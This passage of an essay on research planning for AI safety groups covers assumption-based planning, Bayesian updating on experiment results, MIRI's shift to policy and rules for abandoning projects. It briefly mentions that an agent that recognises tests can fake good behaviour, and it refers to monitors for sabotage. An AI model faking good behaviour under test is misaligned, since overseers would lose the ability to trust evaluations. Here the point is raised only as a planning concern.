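| Staff act on the alerts | They leave more than a fifth of alerts unread for two days | Reduce the number of false alarms | Block suspicious code until somebody has read it |

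Good behaviour in tests would be a poor signpost for the second assumption, because an agent that recognises tests can fake it.

Dewar claims that the method usually uncovers one or two important assumptions that the planners had missed. In 1987 RAND noticed that a proposed Army doctrine assumed an American lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address this. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

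These accounts come from the method's own developers, and nobody knows what the planners would have noticed without it. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove a planning method in the short term, and that even watching one plan for years proves little unless a rival plan runs alongside it. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, a test Wildavsky would not have accepted. Still, the change to the Army's doctrine is better evidence than general satisfaction, because a specific decision seems to have changed.

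Dewar and colleagues found that the method reveals few important assumptions in tentative plans with no limits on resources, because nobody has yet had to give anything up. A research agenda that lists 30 topics without a budget therefore offers few assumptions to test.

### How far one result should move a plan

A signpost shows planners that something has changed, but they still have to decide how much to revise their beliefs. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, if they stated beforehand how likely each result would be under each hypothesis.

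Suppose a research group thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a new method for detecting deception is useful. It tries the method on several test tasks. If the method is useful, the group thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that it will fail on all of them. If it isn't useful, that chance is 0.7. The method fails on every task. The new probability that it is useful is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.34 ≈ 0.18.

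In a hypothetical set of 100 such methods, 60 are useful, and six of those fail every task. The other 40 aren't useful, and 28 of those fail every task. So only six of the 34 that fail are useful.

Suppose the disappointed authors decide, on a second look, that the tasks were very hard and that even a useful method had a 0.5 chance of failing. The calculation becomes 0.30 / 0.58, and their belief falls only to about 0.52. If the group would stop funding the method below 0.3, this revision alone keeps it funded.

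The authors would be unlikely to make the same revision after a success. On the original numbers, passing at least one task would have raised their belief from 0.6 to about 0.82. If a useful method really fails half the time, a pass is also weaker evidence and should raise it only to about 0.71. People who use 0.82 after a pass and 0.52 after a failure can expect to end up at about 0.72 on average (0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.52). Before running the experiment, they can already expect it to make them more confident, so they aren't really testing the method.

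This is why the group should record its predictions first, as scientists do in a registered report. It may still have a good reason to revise them afterwards. If a bug corrupted half the tasks, for example, the failure is weaker evidence. But the group should have a reason other than the disappointing result, and should ask whether it would have looked for the bug after a success. Other researchers' results can also help it decide, as they did when Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders.

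### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI has changed its mind more often than most groups. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In January 2024 it announced that its main aim would now be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, supported by public communication, and that research would be a lower priority (MIRI, 2024).

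MIRI's old strategy depended on two assumptions. The first was that researchers could learn to align advanced AI systems before anyone built them. The second was that governments were even less likely to agree to a halt than researchers were to succeed, so technical work was the better bet. MIRI thought both assumptions had weakened.

MIRI cited its own lack of progress, and its view that most other researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem, as evidence against the first assumption. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that less time remained. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among the MIRI researchers who responded was AGI in nine years.

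It cited the public reaction to warnings in 2023 as evidence against the second. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

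The evidence about governments is the weaker of the two. A senator who asks about doomsday is interested in the risk but may be far from supporting a halt. MIRI didn't claim otherwise, and said its policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. When all the options look this unlikely to succeed, a small change in the evidence can reverse their ranking. For instance, if MIRI had given research a 4% chance of success and policy 2%, revising these to 2% and 3% would have put policy first.

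Critics accepted many of the same facts but drew different conclusions. In a footnote to the announcement, one MIRI colleague agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought MIRI's strength was research. She expected more from technical work on safety standards, aimed at regulators and company decision makers, than from major regulation within one to three years.

In a comment, a reader disputed the evidence about research, arguing that the lack of progress on alignment might show only that everyone had started from the same mistake. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic ideas. Similarly, physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that idea.

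How much repeated failure should lower the estimated chance of solving alignment in time depends heavily on how independent the attempts were. Suppose there is an even chance that people can solve alignment in time, and that if they can, each independent approach has a 20% chance of making clear progress by now. If 15 independent approaches have all failed, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the problem is solvable in time falls from 50% to about 3%. But if the 15 researchers share so many assumptions that they amount to three independent approaches, it falls only to about 34%. MIRI and its critic could agree on every failure and still give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Funding people with different starting points, as the reader recommended, is the way to find out who is right.

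MIRI could reply that it doesn't have time. The reader thought a solution might come within ten years, perhaps much sooner, but the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in about nine years.

Another reader worried that if alignment research began to go well, or merely seemed to, MIRI would lose credibility and people might stop listening to its other arguments. A commenter replying from MIRI's side was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but admitted to being "much less gung-ho" about government intervention without it. The new strategy therefore depends on that premise too, so the premise needs a signpost. The announcement doesn't name one, and choosing one would be hard because the two sides might disagree about whether an apparent breakthrough was genuine.

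MIRI (2024) restated its position more strongly, saying that alignment research had gone far too slowly and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research. Later events give its view of governments some support. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's model Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if competitors in several countries, including China, stop too. But these events resemble the UN interventions in RAND's example. The Commerce Department cited national security, and a government that suspends one model may be just as eager to build the next one.

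### When to leave a plan alone

MIRI worked on its 2017 programme for about three years before giving up. A group that reconsidered its plan after every result might never work on anything for that long, and some research produces nothing visible until late. The reader who compared alignment to physics pointed out that, until the result appears, great conceptual advances often look to outsiders like one person doing something odd.

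Suppose a good project needs a year and the group reviews it every quarter. Results are noisy, so at each review a good project has a 20% chance of looking bad and a bad project has a 70% chance. If the group cancels a project the first time it looks bad, only 41% of good projects survive the year. If it waits for two bad reviews in a row, 90% survive, but so do 22% of bad projects, compared with fewer than 1% under the stricter rule. Waiting is better when good projects are rare and valuable, but not when each bad one occupies people the group urgently needs elsewhere.

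Switching strategies can also leave a group with staff whose skills don't fit the new work. One reader of MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the new strategy as rational and humble, but wondered whether staff whom MIRI had probably hired for their technical knowledge could do policy work. A group that changes direction every year faces this problem repeatedly, and its partners learn not to rely on it.

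Soares argued that a deadline makes patience harder to justify. If AGI may arrive soon, research that is too slow to matter in time is worth abandoning even if it would eventually succeed. But the deadline is a guess. A group that believes AGI is three years away will abandon almost all basic research, and if AGI takes 15 years, the group will have given up work it had time to finish.

A practical compromise is to fix review dates in advance and reopen the plan early only when a signpost appears for a load-bearing assumption. The sabotage team would carry on after a disappointing month but meet at once if the monitor missed most of the cases that outsiders had planted. A group can also divide its people. When MIRI gave up on its 2017 programme as a main effort, some staff left, some tried other experiments, and some stayed to see whether they could rescue the original research.
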